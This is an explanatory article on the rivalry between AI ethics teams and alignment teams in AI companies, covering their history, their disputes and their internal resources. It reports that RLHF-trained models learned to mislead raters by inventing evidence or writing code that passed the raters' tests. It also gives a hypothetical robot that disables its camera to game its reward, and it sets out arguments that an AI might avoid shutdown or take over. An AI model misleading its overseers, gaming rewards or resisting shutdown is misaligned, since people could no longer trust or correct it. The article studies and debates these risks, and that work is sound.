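# Ethics teams and alignment teams inside AI companies: rivalry, suspicion and cuts

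## What are ethics teams and alignment teams, and why did companies set up both?

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) have employed two kinds of specialist to address its risks. Ethics teams, which many companies call "responsible AI" teams, study and try to reduce harms that AI systems already cause, such as discrimination in lending or loss of privacy. Alignment teams try to make future, more capable systems do what people intend. Their members worry most about catastrophic risk, the possibility that AI causes mass death, lasting loss of human control or damage on a similar scale.

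Ethics teams and alignment teams have sometimes worked as colleagues, but they have also distrusted each other for years, and companies have cut both. Google's ethics team lost its two leads in the winter of 2020–21, and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, dissolved its Superalignment team in 2024. It is hard to judge whether one kind of team loses because the other gains, or both lose to the same commercial pressure, without knowing what each does and why a company would pay for it.

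### One task from each side

In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested three commercial gender classifiers, programs that guess from a photograph whether a face belongs to a man or a woman. They first examined two photo collections used as benchmarks for facial analysis. Using a skin-type scale approved by dermatologists, they found that lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of one collection and 86.2% of the other. A product can fail on most of the dark faces in such a collection and still get a good overall score. So they assembled a set of faces balanced by gender and skin type and measured the products' error rates separately for darker women, lighter women, darker men and lighter men. Error rates were highest for darker-skinned women, reaching 34.7%, while no product got more than 0.8% wrong for lighter-skinned men.

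A language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, first learns to continue text. Developers then commonly apply reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a sample of the model's answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict those ratings, and the developers adjust the first model until its answers score well with the second. The developers want correct answers, but this process rewards answers that raters are predicted to approve of. Where raters make mistakes, an answer that exploits the mistake scores as well as a correct one.

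Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this happens in practice. Three of the nine authors worked at Anthropic, an AI company. The researchers trained two small models with ordinary RLHF, one to answer questions about long passages and one to solve programming problems, and asked 45 people to judge answers from before and after the training. Raters had three minutes for a reading question and ten for a program. Approval rose by 6.0 or 9.4 percentage points on the reading questions, depending on the reward model, and by 14.3 on programming, while correctness barely changed. More worryingly, the share of wrong answers that raters accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with the reward model built for the reading task, and by 18.3 points on programming.

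The trained models had learned recognisable tricks, such as inventing evidence for a wrong choice or writing faulty programs that passed the raters' own tests. "Deceive" is a strong word for this, since nothing in the experiment shows that a model meant to fool anyone. The hurried raters and small models also limit how far the figures generalise, as does the training for programming, which rewarded passing the two simplest tests because the researchers lacked enough human ratings. But a detection method that works almost perfectly on models deliberately trained to write flawed code did no better than chance here, which makes the finding harder to dismiss.

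Despite the dispute between their fields, the two studies followed a similar pattern. In both, the main number looked good, and only a second measurement revealed the problem.

### Where the ethics teams came from

The academic field came before the company teams. In December 2014 two computer-science researchers ran a workshop at NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The notice by Hardt and Barocas, *Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning*, described growing anxiety about automated decisions in areas such as employment, health care and policing. The workshop ran for over four years and grew into a conference, then called FAT* and now FAccT, which first met at New York University's law school in February 2018. *Gender Shades* appeared there. The organisers expected more than 450 people, including lawyers and social scientists, according to ACM FAccT's press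 release. The MacArthur Foundation, Google and Facebook Research helped pay for the conference, so its first funders included companies whose products the field would examine.

People moved easily between the conference and the companies. Solon Barocas, who co-founded the conference, belongs to FATE (fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics), a group at Microsoft's research laboratory in New York, according to Data & Society. The group has existed since at least March 2017, the date of Microsoft Research's web page *FATE*. Timnit Gebru was at the same laboratory when she published *Gender Shades* with Joy Buolamwini.

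At Google, employees pushed for an ethics team. Margaret Mitchell arrived from Microsoft in 2016 and looked for ways to stop Google's products from doing disproportionate harm to particular groups. The Ethical AI team began in 2017, when two colleagues asked her to become their manager, according to Bloomberg's *Google Turmoil Exposes Cracks Long in Making for Top AI Watchdog*. "This team wasn't started because Google was feeling particularly magnanimous," said Alex Hanna, one of its researchers. Gebru joined as co-lead in September 2018. The team was part of Google Brain, an AI research division, according to Fortune's 2021 report on Mitchell's announcement that Google had fired her. It did independent research and advised the company, which took some of the advice and resisted some.

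A typical product of the team was the Model Card, a short document that sets out what a model is for, how well it works and where it fails. In *From Boggle to Google*, a post on Google's own blog, Mitchell told Jana (2020) that OpenAI had decided to apply the idea to its systems too.

DeepMind, the London laboratory owned by Google's parent company, announced a unit called Ethics & Society in October 2017. Legassick and Harding (2017), in *Why we launched DeepMind Ethics & Society*, gave it two aims, to help technologists put ethics into practice and to help society direct the effects of AI. They did not mention the health data controversy that SiliconANGLE put in its headline, *Following health data controversy, Google's DeepMind forms AI ethics unit* (2017). The unit had eight staff. Its outside fellows included the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whom IBTimes UK described as known for work on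 existential risk, and The Jakarta Post (2017) presented the launch as an effort to ease fears of AI veering out of human control. Legassick and Harding also cited research on racism in criminal-justice algorithms as a model, so one small unit could still cover both existential risk and algorithmic discrimination.

### "Concrete Problems" and the first alignment groups

Alignment work began further from any product. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace it to Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argued that a machine far more intelligent than people could escape their control and destroy them. They also stress the influence of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out where money and effort do the most good. Parts of the movement give very high priority to preventing human extinction. Few machine-learning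 researchers knew what to do with such arguments. In *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion* (2016), Chris Olah of Google called most earlier discussion "very hypothetical and speculative" and announced a paper meant to change that.

The paper was Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Three of its six authors worked at Google Brain, the division that would house the Ethical AI team a year later. One came from OpenAI, and the others from Stanford and Berkeley. Their subject was accidents: cases where a designer has a task in mind and the system produces harmful results that the designer did not expect. They illustrated five research problems with an imaginary office-cleaning robot:

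- **Side effects.** The robot knocks over a vase because that way it cleans faster.
- **Reward hacking.** Rewarded for seeing no mess, it switches off its own camera.
- **Scalable oversight.** It should bin sweet wrappers and keep lost phones, but nobody has time to check every object.
- **Safe exploration.** It may experiment with mopping, though not by putting a wet mop in a socket.
- **Distributional shift.** Habits that it learned in an office become dangerous on a factory floor.

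The first two problems come from giving the system the wrong goal, the third from a goal that takes too many resources to check often, and the last two from the way the system learns. Wen and colleagues were working on the second and third eight years later. Amodei and colleagues wrote that accidents could be discussed productively without invoking extreme scenarios such as superintelligence. They also declared strong support for work on fairness and privacy, and predicted a "fruitful intersection" with their own. One experiment they proposed belongs to both fields. They wanted a speech recogniser that could detect when it was likely to get noisy or accented speech wrong, because existing systems were usually overconfident in their wrong transcriptions. An alignment researcher would classify this problem as distributional shift, and a fairness researcher would see it as a product failing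 people with accents.

The companies were already working on alignment. OpenAI's *Concrete AI safety problems* (2016) pointed readers to a recent paper by DeepMind and the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, and described safety as ensuring that systems "do what people actually want them to do". Dario Amodei had left Google Brain for OpenAI by August 2016, according to his interview on a podcast from the Future of Life Institute (2016), a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. The institute had given a grant to Amodei's co-author Paul Christiano, who was also the first author of the 2017 paper that Wen and colleagues cite for RLHF.

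Companies set up the two kinds of team for different reasons. They created ethics teams in response to criticism, from the public and their own staff, of software that was already sorting loan applicants and faces. Alignment teams grew out of the research interests of people who built the systems. Their employers could see a use for the results, because a machine that misunderstands its task is a poor product, and Amodei and colleagues warned that accidents could make the public lose trust in automated systems. Fewer companies had this second motive, and Piper (2022), in *There are two factions working to prevent AI dangers*, still found that fewer laboratories had alignment teams than ethics teams.

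### How the two compare

The table describes the usual case. The row on funders concerns the wider research fields, since the companies pay their own teams.

| | Ethics teams | Alignment teams |
|---|---|---|
| Disciplines | Computer science together with law, sociology, anthropology and the study of science and technology | Machine learning, with roots in the philosophy of existential risk |
| Methods | Comparing error rates across groups, examining datasets, consulting the people affected | Experiments on models in training, tests for reward hacking, study of a model's internal workings |
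| Publication venues | FAccT and AIES (a conference on AI, ethics and society), besides the large technical conferences | Large technical conferences such as ICLR and NeurIPS, preprints, company blogs |
| Outside funders | MacArthur Foundation, the Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative, technology companies | Future of Life Institute |
| Usual place in the organisation | A research division, with an advisory role towards product groups | A research laboratory that also builds the models |
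| Usual output | Audits, documentation such as Model Cards, advice on products | Training methods, tests of models, papers on how training fails |

Roytburg and Miller measured how separate the two research communities are. They collected 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and sorted them by keyword into 2,874 purely on safety, 2,959 purely on ethics and 609 mixed. In the network of co-authors, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one community. But the communities still overlap considerably, because 51% of authors with at least two papers had published on both sides by the same keyword test. The study left out preprints and covered universities as well as companies.

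### Groups that fit neither side

Trust and safety staff detect and stop abuse, such as fraud or harassment, of products already on the market. Like ethics teams, they deal with present harms, but they police users rather than examine the product itself.

Preparedness is OpenAI's name for testing whether its models could enable severe harm, for example with biological weapons or cyberattacks. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, notes that persuasion was one of the programme's four main categories. The scale of the harm puts this work close to alignment, but the mechanism is different because a model can help a terrorist by doing exactly what its user asks.

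Policy researchers study which laws and standards AI needs, and they may take up either set of concerns. Verity Harding, who co-led DeepMind's ethics unit, had worked in public policy at Google. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues listed abuse and policy as topics related to accidents but separate from them.

### One technique, two aims

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) can serve the goals of either team. Suppose a company pays people to choose the better of two answers. If it tells them to reject answers that repeat a racial stereotype, the training reduces a present harm, and if it tells them to reject answers in which the model claims to have finished work it never did, the training serves alignment. The procedure and the code are the same in both cases, and both depend on raters noticing the problem. A rater who fails to spot an invented piece of evidence in three minutes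 will probably also miss a subtle slant against some group.

According to Roytburg and Miller, safety researchers see alignment as a problem of control and ask whether the model has really taken on the goal its developers gave it. Ethics researchers see it as a problem of justice and ask who wrote the instructions for the raters and whose interests those instructions serve.

### The dispute over labels

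Both sides therefore use the word "alignment". Microsoft Research says that its FATE group works closely with a "Sociotechnical Alignment Center", though FATE is clearly not an alignment team in the sense used above.

"Safety" is more bitterly contested. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Raji and Dobbe (2024) compared three of the five problems with real failures. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, while its operator was looking at a phone. This resembles a technical problem of absent supervision, but American accident investigators found that Uber's managers could monitor operators and rarely did, and they blamed an "inadequate safety culture". Raji and Dobbe conclude that safety research focuses too much on the developer's control over the system and too little on institutions, power and the people a system affects. Their cases show that a technical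 fix does little good in a company that will not use it, but a handful of cases they chose themselves cannot establish that technical faults are rare. In a fatal Tesla crash they also discuss, the car failed to recognise the danger at all.

Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, criticize nearly every label for the two fields. They argue that using "safety" only for extinction risk implies that a biased policing tool isn't a safety issue for the people it harms, and that using "ethics" only for bias ignores that concern for future generations is also an ethical position. They add that "near-term" can sound belittling and "long-term" self-congratulatory. Häggström, who places himself mostly on the safety side, would drop "long-term" because many experts now expect the decisive advances within years. He says the two fields differ mostly in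 emphasis.

From here on, "ethics team" means a company group that studies or reduces present harms, and "alignment team" means one that works on making more capable systems do what people intend, whatever the company calls them. "Safety" alone is too ambiguous to name either. Both terms describe a group's work, not its members' beliefs. Bristow and colleagues point out that views on AI risk do not fall into two camps, and an engineer on an ethics team may well worry about extinction.

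## What does each side hold against the other, and how well do the charges stand up?

Scott Aaronson, a leading expert on quantum computing, began a year's leave from his university in 2022 to work on alignment at OpenAI. In a talk that November, he admitted that a few months earlier he had thought "AI ethics" and "AI safety" were more or less the same thing, but said he had since learned that the two communities "despise each other". Häggström, who retells the story, thinks the remark is exaggerated but truer than one might wish.

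Roytburg and Miller call the split a schism. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington and a prominent critic of talk about catastrophic risk, had already objected to that word in a July 2023 post titled *Talking about a 'schism' is ahistorical*. She has a point about the history, since a schism divides something that was once whole and these two fields grew from separate roots. Bristow and colleagues also cite the post for the views that alignment work contains nothing of value and that elites dwell on extinction because AI will probably hurt everybody else before it hurts them. Someone who holds those views is unlikely to accept that the two camps belong to one field.

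### The pause letter and its critics

The quarrel reached a wide public in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people eventually signed. Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023) quotes the letter's questions, including whether people should "develop nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us".

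The letter cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on the risks of large language models. The researchers who wrote that paper rejected the letter. "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have," said Margaret Mitchell, formerly of Google's Ethical AI team, in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*.

On 31 March, DAIR (2023), a research institute that Timnit Gebru founded, published a joint reply by Mitchell, Gebru, Bender and their co-author Angelina McMillan-Major. They agreed with parts of the letter, including its proposal for watermarks to help people tell real media from synthetic and its view that unelected technology executives should not make decisions about AI alone. They considered the rest "fearmongering and AI hype". They blamed longtermism, a philosophy that gives great moral weight to the many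 people who might live in the far future, for drawing attention to hypothetical dangers and away from what AI companies were already doing. They wrote that those companies exploited workers and took other people's data on a massive scale, while synthetic media spread and power became concentrated among a few people.

They also objected to the language of "digital minds", because it may lead people to trust a chatbot too much and to blame the software for harm that its builders caused. The four wanted regulation that would make companies disclose their training data and model designs and answer for what their products put out. They wanted the people most affected to have a say, including gig workers, artists whose work companies had taken, and workers traumatised by filtering the output of AI systems.

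Their reply is strongest on accountability, because a six-month pause would have done little for someone whose job is to filter that output. Its weakest claim is that the letter "addresses none of the ongoing harms". Their own list of those harms includes synthetic media, and they had just endorsed the letter's call for watermarking, which is a measure against it.

### Is catastrophic risk too speculative to act on?

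Bristow and colleagues trace much of the quarrel to a disagreement about probability. Alignment researchers generally expect that people will one day be able to build autonomous agents that nobody can control. Ethics researchers generally give this a negligible chance in the foreseeable future. They complain that the other side attaches probabilities to catastrophes without evidence and never explains how those catastrophes would happen. The ethicist Meredith Whittaker called catastrophic risk "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story".

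El Louadi (2025) makes a recent version of the charge in *Humanity in the Age of AI*. He challenges two 2025 publications, the scenario "AI 2027" and the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. By his account, their authors think AI will almost certainly destroy humanity or make it obsolete within a decade. He breaks their case into three linked steps: an "intelligence explosion" in which AI rapidly becomes more capable, a superintelligence that results from it, and goals in that superintelligence that turn out to be lethal.

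An argument that relies on a chain of claims is easy to attack because doubts about the links compound. If each of the three links has an even chance of holding, given that the earlier ones do, all three hold one time in eight (½ × ½ × ½). That is enough to refute a claim of near-certainty, but a one-in-eight chance of extinction would still be the most important fact about the technology. To justify ignoring the danger, a critic has to show that at least one link is close to impossible.

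Häggström's case that advanced AI could be dangerous has three parts. First, machines can in principle far surpass people at the skills needed to take over the world, since evolution produced the human brain by a crude search and is unlikely to have found the best possible design. Second, developers may build such machines fairly soon. Third, such a machine may act against human interests unless its developers get its goals right. He argues that high intelligence is compatible with almost any goal, and that a system can reach almost any goal more easily if it gathers resources and avoids being switched off. He admits that this third part is "not literally proven".

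The first part is hard to deny, and the second is a forecast on which experts differ. The third can be partly tested by experiment. Wen and colleagues found that ordinary training taught small models to win approval for wrong answers, so a model can learn something other than what its developers want. Getting from a model that fools hurried raters to one that overpowers humanity takes several further steps, and the critics are entitled to ask for more evidence for those steps.

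Häggström complains that ethicists who dismiss the danger of AI killing everybody rarely explain in any detail why they think it negligible. He suggests some psychological reasons, including a habit of opening talks with a joke about science fiction and a political outlook in which every problem is a conflict between privileged and marginalised groups, which leaves no place for a danger to everyone. He calls this the most speculative part of his essay. It is also the least fair, because he objects when critics explain his own side's beliefs by their origins.

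### The distraction claim

Catastrophic risks from AI could be real and still get too much attention. The factual part of the complaint is the distraction claim, which holds that attention to these risks takes attention or money away from present harms. In *Beyond the robot apocalypse*, Jecker, Atuire and colleagues (2024) argue that the remedy for biased algorithms and exploited workers is to work with the people already affected, not "to direct our gaze to the distant future". Roytburg and Miller describe the fear behind this argument as "deferred justice", in which fairness has to wait until someone has dealt with the speculative risks.

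Whether attention to catastrophe reduces attention to present harms depends on whether the total is fixed, as Häggström points out. If newspapers print 100 articles a month on the dangers of AI, split evenly between the two, and never print more, then raising coverage of catastrophe to 70 articles leaves 30 for present harms. But alarm about catastrophe might make editors take the whole subject more seriously. If they print 160 articles and give 90 to catastrophe, present harms get 70, up from 50.

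Häggström describes two early attempts to find out which picture is closer to the truth. Grunewald (2023) tracked several indicators of attention and resources for AI ethics after the burst of publicity about catastrophic risk in spring 2023, and found that they rose substantially. But ChatGPT had just made everything about AI newsworthy, so the talk of extinction may not have caused the rise and may even have limited it. Friedrich (2023) avoided this problem by running an experiment, in which people who were first introduced to alignment concerns became more supportive of work on ethics problems.

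Hoes and Gilardi, of the University of Zurich, tested the distraction claim on a large scale in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three online experiments, people in the United States and Britain saw different portrayals of AI's risks, including "doomsday" accounts and accounts of immediate problems such as bias, and gave their views on those risks. If the distraction claim were true of these participants, the doomsday accounts should have made them less worried about present harms. According to DIZH, a Zurich research programme, their concern about current problems stayed high.

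When Hoes announced the paper, she put the sample at 10,800 and said that people consistently ranked bias, misinformation and job loss above "sci-fi doom". *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong by someone who takes catastrophic risk seriously, calls the phrase obnoxious. But it says the phrase makes the paper's finding more believable, because any bias Hoes had would have favoured the opposite result.

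The experiments are strong evidence against one version of the claim, that the public can worry about only one kind of danger at a time. Hoes put the conclusion modestly, telling the University of Zurich that the debate about long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. But ethics researchers worry at least as much about regulators, academics and funders. A survey respondent can be very worried about every danger at once, whereas a manager who can afford ten salaries cannot hire ten people for each of two teams. The public doesn't set that manager's budget, and the experiments didn't test how managers divide one.

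Extinction may not be an effective subject for a campaign. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages about it have failed to mobilise people for long, because people avoid thinking about death, misjudge exponential growth and see no connection with their own lives. Concern rises more when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health. If they are right, ethics researchers and the alignment researchers who hoped to use extinction in campaigns have both overestimated how much public attention it can capture.

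Complaints about distraction come mostly from ethicists. Häggström began his essay expecting to find each side accusing the other of taking all the attention, but found that calls for the other side to step back came overwhelmingly from ethicists. He is closer to the alignment side himself, and the imbalance proves less than it seems to, because people who are getting the attention have little reason to complain about it. Apart from the odd snide remark, the closest he found to a similar complaint about ethicists came from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the technology behind today's AI, who thought that machines replacing humanity were a more serious threat than bias, "even though bias and discrimination are happening now and need to be confronted urgently".

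Others on Hinton's side have been less careful. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in 2022 that people working on long-term AI policy tend to minimise present harms. Clark largely shares their concerns, so his criticism is better evidence than the same complaint from an opponent. Bristow and colleagues report that ethics researchers have heard their subjects dismissed as "pet issues" and have watched alignment supporters gloat over their own press coverage.

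### Donors and ideology

Ethics researchers also distrust the other side's funding. The Musk Foundation gave the Future of Life Institute about €3.5 million in 2021, more than any other listed donor, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*. Elon Musk had co-founded OpenAI and left on poor terms in 2018, so he was not a neutral supporter of the letter's demand that laboratories like OpenAI pause their work. Mitchell told Reuters that the letter's priorities served the institute's supporters.

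A donor's interests are a reason to check an argument, but they cannot show that it is wrong. The same objection also applies to the ethics side. Google and Facebook helped to pay for the conference where *Gender Shades* appeared, and the DAIR reply itself described academics in the current AI boom as largely dependent on Silicon Valley's money. The ethics side has a stronger case when it says that rich donors can choose which questions get studied, because a small group of funders with similar beliefs can skew a young field even if everyone in it is honest.

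Gebru and Torres made the charge about beliefs in 2024, against the effort to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do almost any intellectual task. They trace its appeal to seven overlapping movements, which they abbreviate as TESCREAL: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. They argue that the values behind the project go back to the eugenics of twentieth-century Britain and America, which tried to "improve" the population by controlling who had children. In their view, people building AGI today share the same discriminatory attitudes and use the language of "safety" to avoid answering for systems that harm marginalised groups. They want researchers to build systems for defined tasks instead, because safety rules are possible for such systems.

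Torres also predicts that alignment researchers who want AI development to slow down will join the companies racing towards superintelligence as soon as they believe they have solved alignment, because they share the same dream. Häggström used to find this absurd. He now concedes that some facts fit it, since the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all give "at least lip service" to the dangers and race ahead anyway.

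Even so, the argument from ideology does not settle whether the risk is real, because whether a machine would resist being switched off does not depend on who first worried about it. Gebru and Torres could still be right about the motives of the people building AGI, but Bristow and colleagues note that the critics themselves acknowledge uncertainty about how many developers hold these beliefs. Concern about catastrophe also does not require longtermism. Häggström, who accepts the philosophy, now advises against using it in public debate. He reasons that if AI might kill the people alive today within years, nobody needs to appeal to the interests of people who might live thousands of years from now.

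He also rightly faults Gebru and Torres for quoting Hinton's comparison without its last fourteen words, which are about confronting bias urgently. The omission makes Hinton seem indifferent to bias, when he had only ranked it second. Their practical advice still holds, because a tool for one defined task is easier to test than a system meant to do anything. An alignment researcher can accept that without accepting their claims about eugenics.

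### Does talk of extinction flatter the companies?

A company that warns its product is dangerously powerful is also advertising that power. *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* (Bender, 2023) contrasts science that investigates real harms with "glorified press releases about existential risks". In a related objection, Gebru told TIME that people like to "imagine the machine is sentient and that there are no humans involved", and she believes the industry encourages this to hide its dependence on badly paid workers.

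Bristow and colleagues explain how a company might gain. Investors pay more for a technology that they think will transform the world, and recruits like to work on something momentous. Frightened politicians seek advice from the people who claim to understand the danger, and those people work for the companies. The resulting rules may burden small competitors more than large firms, or apply only to some future machine and so postpone action on copyright and privacy.

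The one-sentence statement of May 2023 is a better example of this than the pause letter, whose signatories asked companies to stop what they were doing. More than 350 people signed the statement, which said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Goudarzi (2023) lists Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind among the signatories, but the statement did not commit either company to anything.

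But a warning can benefit AI companies and still be true. An oil company would gain from a report that a rival's wells leak, and that would not make the report false. Hinton signed as an emeritus professor, along with other researchers, and advertising does not obviously explain all of their signatures. Some ethics researchers ask only that alignment researchers acknowledge the benefit to companies, whether or not the danger is real. Alignment researchers could do this without giving up any of their arguments.

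### The case against ethics work

Alignment researchers mainly accuse ethics researchers of ignoring where the technology is going. They argue that if AI systems will soon be able to act on their own and nobody knows how to control them, correcting a biased loan program is like rearranging deck chairs on the *Titanic*, an image Bristow and colleagues use. Alignment researchers also object to getting insults instead of reasons. Bristow and colleagues' list of these insults includes "fetish", "pseudo-religious" and, for large language models, "spicy autocorrect".

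They are right about the insults. "Spicy autocorrect" describes how a language model begins its training, not what it can do when a company connects it to other software and lets it act. The *Titanic* comparison assumes that the ship is sinking, which is the point in dispute. It also undervalues the work of fixing current systems. A person refused a loan by a faulty program has already been harmed, and a regulator who learns to inspect that program will be better prepared for a more dangerous one. Bristow and colleagues note that both sides fear that flaws in today's technology will be harder to undo later.

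Another accusation is that ethics researchers turn technical questions into political ones. Roytburg and Miller give a restrained version, which they call the scoping argument. An engineer asked for "justice" or "inclusivity" may not know what to change in a model's design or training. This is a fair criticism of some writing on AI ethics but plainly unfair to *Gender Shades*, which gave the developers four error rates to improve.

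But some of the questions really are political. Suppose that half of the people rating a chatbot's answers find a joke about religion harmless and the other half find it degrading. A better training method will make the chatbot follow whichever half the company chooses, but the company still has to choose. Ethics researchers sometimes overlook that a technical problem would remain even if every rater agreed, because the model might still learn to produce answers that fool them.

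Another argument is that companies will deal with present harms anyway, because discrimination is bad for business. A face classifier that gets a third of darker-skinned women wrong is a defective product, and its maker loses customers. On this view, scarce effort should go to dangers that the market won't correct, such as a catastrophe that might come in ten years, which no customer complains about now.

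The argument works where the people harmed are paying customers who can see what went wrong. Often the people harmed are not the buyers and cannot see the fault. When a bank buys a loan program, for example, an applicant the program wrongly refuses never learns why and has no contract with its maker. The classifiers in *Gender Shades* were already on sale when Buolamwini and Gebru measured the gap. The same objection applies to alignment research. Reinforcement learning from human feedback makes chatbots follow instructions better, which customers pay for, so companies have a commercial reason to develop that too. In both fields, work that finds faults nobody has yet complained about is the most likely to need protection from the market.

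### How far apart the two fields are

Personal hostility is hard to measure, but co-authorship is recorded. Roytburg and Miller's figure of 83.1% measures homophily, the tendency of people to work with others like themselves, as the share of co-author links within a field. With three pairs of safety researchers, two pairs of ethics researchers and one mixed pair, for example, five of the six links are within a field, so homophily is 83.3%. Three of the four links that involve a safety researcher are internal (75%), as are two of the three that involve an ethics researcher (67%). The real shares are almost the same, at 73.5% for safety and 68.2% for ethics. If two groups of equal size chose partners at random, about half of all links would be within a group.

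The separation looks large, but part of it comes from the method. Roytburg and Miller label authors by the keywords in their papers, then use the same papers to decide who is linked to whom. A jointly written safety paper therefore pushes both people towards the safety label and also counts as a link between them. The researchers found far more separation than in networks with randomly shuffled labels, but that comparison doesn't correct for the problem, because shuffling breaks the connection between label and paper that causes it.

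A second oddity follows from the definitions. Somebody with only safety papers can never have written with somebody who has only ethics papers, because their joint paper would give at least one of them a mixed record. So every collaboration between the two sides must include an author who has published in both fields. Although the fields are separate, such authors make up just over half of the network, and the calculation behind the 83.1% figure apparently assigned each of them to one side.

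Roytburg and Miller also argue that a few people hold the two fields together. They found the shortest chain of co-authors, in which A has written with B and B with C, from each safety researcher to each ethics researcher. The best-connected 1% of authors, about 46 people, stood on 58.0% of these chains. With the ethics and safety labels shuffled, the figure was still 52.9%. Most of the concentration therefore has little to do with ethics and safety, because prolific authors connect people in a network of this kind however it is divided.

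The distance between researchers is somewhat clearer evidence of separation. Co-author links connected 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs within five steps, compared with 21.5% in the shuffled network. When Roytburg and Miller removed the 400 best-connected authors, homophily rose to 90.7%, leaving the remaining researchers more divided.

Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers and interviewed 17 for *Studying People to Study AI*, mainly to learn why the field does so little research with human subjects, such as experiments or interviews with users. They grouped the researchers by method, as technical, sociotechnical, governance or normative, rather than into two camps. Even so, 77 of the 93 said they belonged to more than one area.

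The survey found surprisingly little disagreement about how serious the dangers are. Participants rated four scenarios, and the groups broadly agreed that human extinction and biased decisions were both high risks and that biased decisions were the more immediate. Governance researchers saw all four scenarios as more imminent than their colleagues did. People who accept an invitation to a study like this are probably more conciliatory than those who write angry open letters, but the answers are still hard to reconcile with the idea that each field thinks the other's subject is worthless.

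The groups differed more over methods and collaboration, and such differences can sustain distrust even without a disagreement about extinction. Technical researchers collaborated across disciplines less than the others and valued research with human subjects less than sociotechnical researchers did. One technical interviewee thought qualitative evidence might be "easier to manipulate" than numbers. Another feared that if she did human studies, colleagues in her theoretical group would think she was there only because she was a woman and was doing "'woman' research".

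Bo and colleagues recruited mainly through the annual conference of the International Association for Safe & Ethical AI, which tries to bring both fields together. Some participants felt that its community still leaned towards safety, and an academic who works on governance said this was because "the safety groups have money and presence". That is one experienced person's impression of a conference community. It is weak evidence about which team has the money inside a company, because about 71% of those surveyed worked in universities and only one of the seventeen interviewees worked in industry.

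## What do the two kinds of team compete for inside a company?

Ethics teams and alignment teams both need staff, computing power, access to models before release, freedom to publish, and the chief executive's attention. They also need a mandate, which sets out what a team is formally entitled to do, above all whether it can delay or stop a launch. Their companies' main business is releasing products, and product teams want most of these things too, so an ethics or alignment team can lose out without the other gaining anything.

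### The interview evidence

Researchers have interviewed ethics staff, so much more is known about them than about alignment staff. In late 2019, Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 people from 19 organisations who worked on responsible AI in ways that directly affected products (*Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, 2020). Fourteen of them did this work alone, and eleven did it as volunteers on top of their official jobs.

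For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues approached more than 150 people and interviewed 25, of whom 21 worked or had worked on responsible AI at technology companies. Many refused because they had signed non-disclosure agreements or because company lawyers advised against taking part, so the study probably misses some of the people with most to lose. It may also include too many people with a grievance.

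Neither study can show how common a problem is across the industry, but they describe much the same obstacles, which seem to have lasted. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies published up to August 2025. It found that awareness had grown and the work had become more professional, but training was still limited and employers' support was uneven. Five of the nine researchers work at Microsoft, so hostility to the industry is unlikely to explain the negative findings.

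Nobody appears to have published a comparable study of alignment staff inside companies. Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues did an ethnography of the AI safety community in 2024, but according to *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), they observed forums, forecasting platforms and prize competitions. *Organization Matters* (2025) comes closer. It reports interviews with red-teamers, people who try to provoke an AI system into harmful output. Many of them work inside technology companies, but they do testing, not alignment research. Any comparison between the two kinds of team therefore relies on interviews for ethics teams and on personal testimony and press reports for alignment teams.

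### Mandate

An ethics team needs a mandate more than an alignment team does, because it usually finds faults in products that only other teams can repair. Ali and colleagues found that product managers controlled the time and money for repairs, so ethics staff had to persuade them. Colleagues were mostly friendly until a recommendation threatened a launch date. "Sometimes, no VP is willing to advocate for our team getting in the way" of a launch, said Morgan (a pseudonym), a former ethics worker at a large company. Some ethics workers asked for a delay to fix a fault, but the manager in charge refused, according to Stanford HAI's *Ethics Teams in Tech Are Stymied by Lack of Support* (2023).

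A director at another large company told Ali that he had never needed to consult its fairness team. He said fairness problems rarely surfaced because the company was well managed. Academics had publicly criticised the company several times for racial bias in its algorithms.

Because an ethics team lacks a mandate, it depends unusually heavily on metrics, the numbers a company uses to judge its staff. Product teams work towards targets such as revenue or monthly users. James, a doctoral student who had interned at a company that depended on user engagement, had to prove that the company would lose more money by leaving a harmful feature alone than by restraining it. He never saw anyone produce evidence that strong. Most of the people Rakova and colleagues interviewed said that existing metrics failed to capture what their work achieved. This is unsurprising, since a successful ethics review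 often means that something bad did not happen.

Some ethics workers get around this by using different words. Kate, who had worked on AI ethics at several companies, rarely said "fairness" or "ethics" to engineers and instead offered to help them make a better product. This works when the fair product is also the better one, but leaves her with little to say when fairness costs money.

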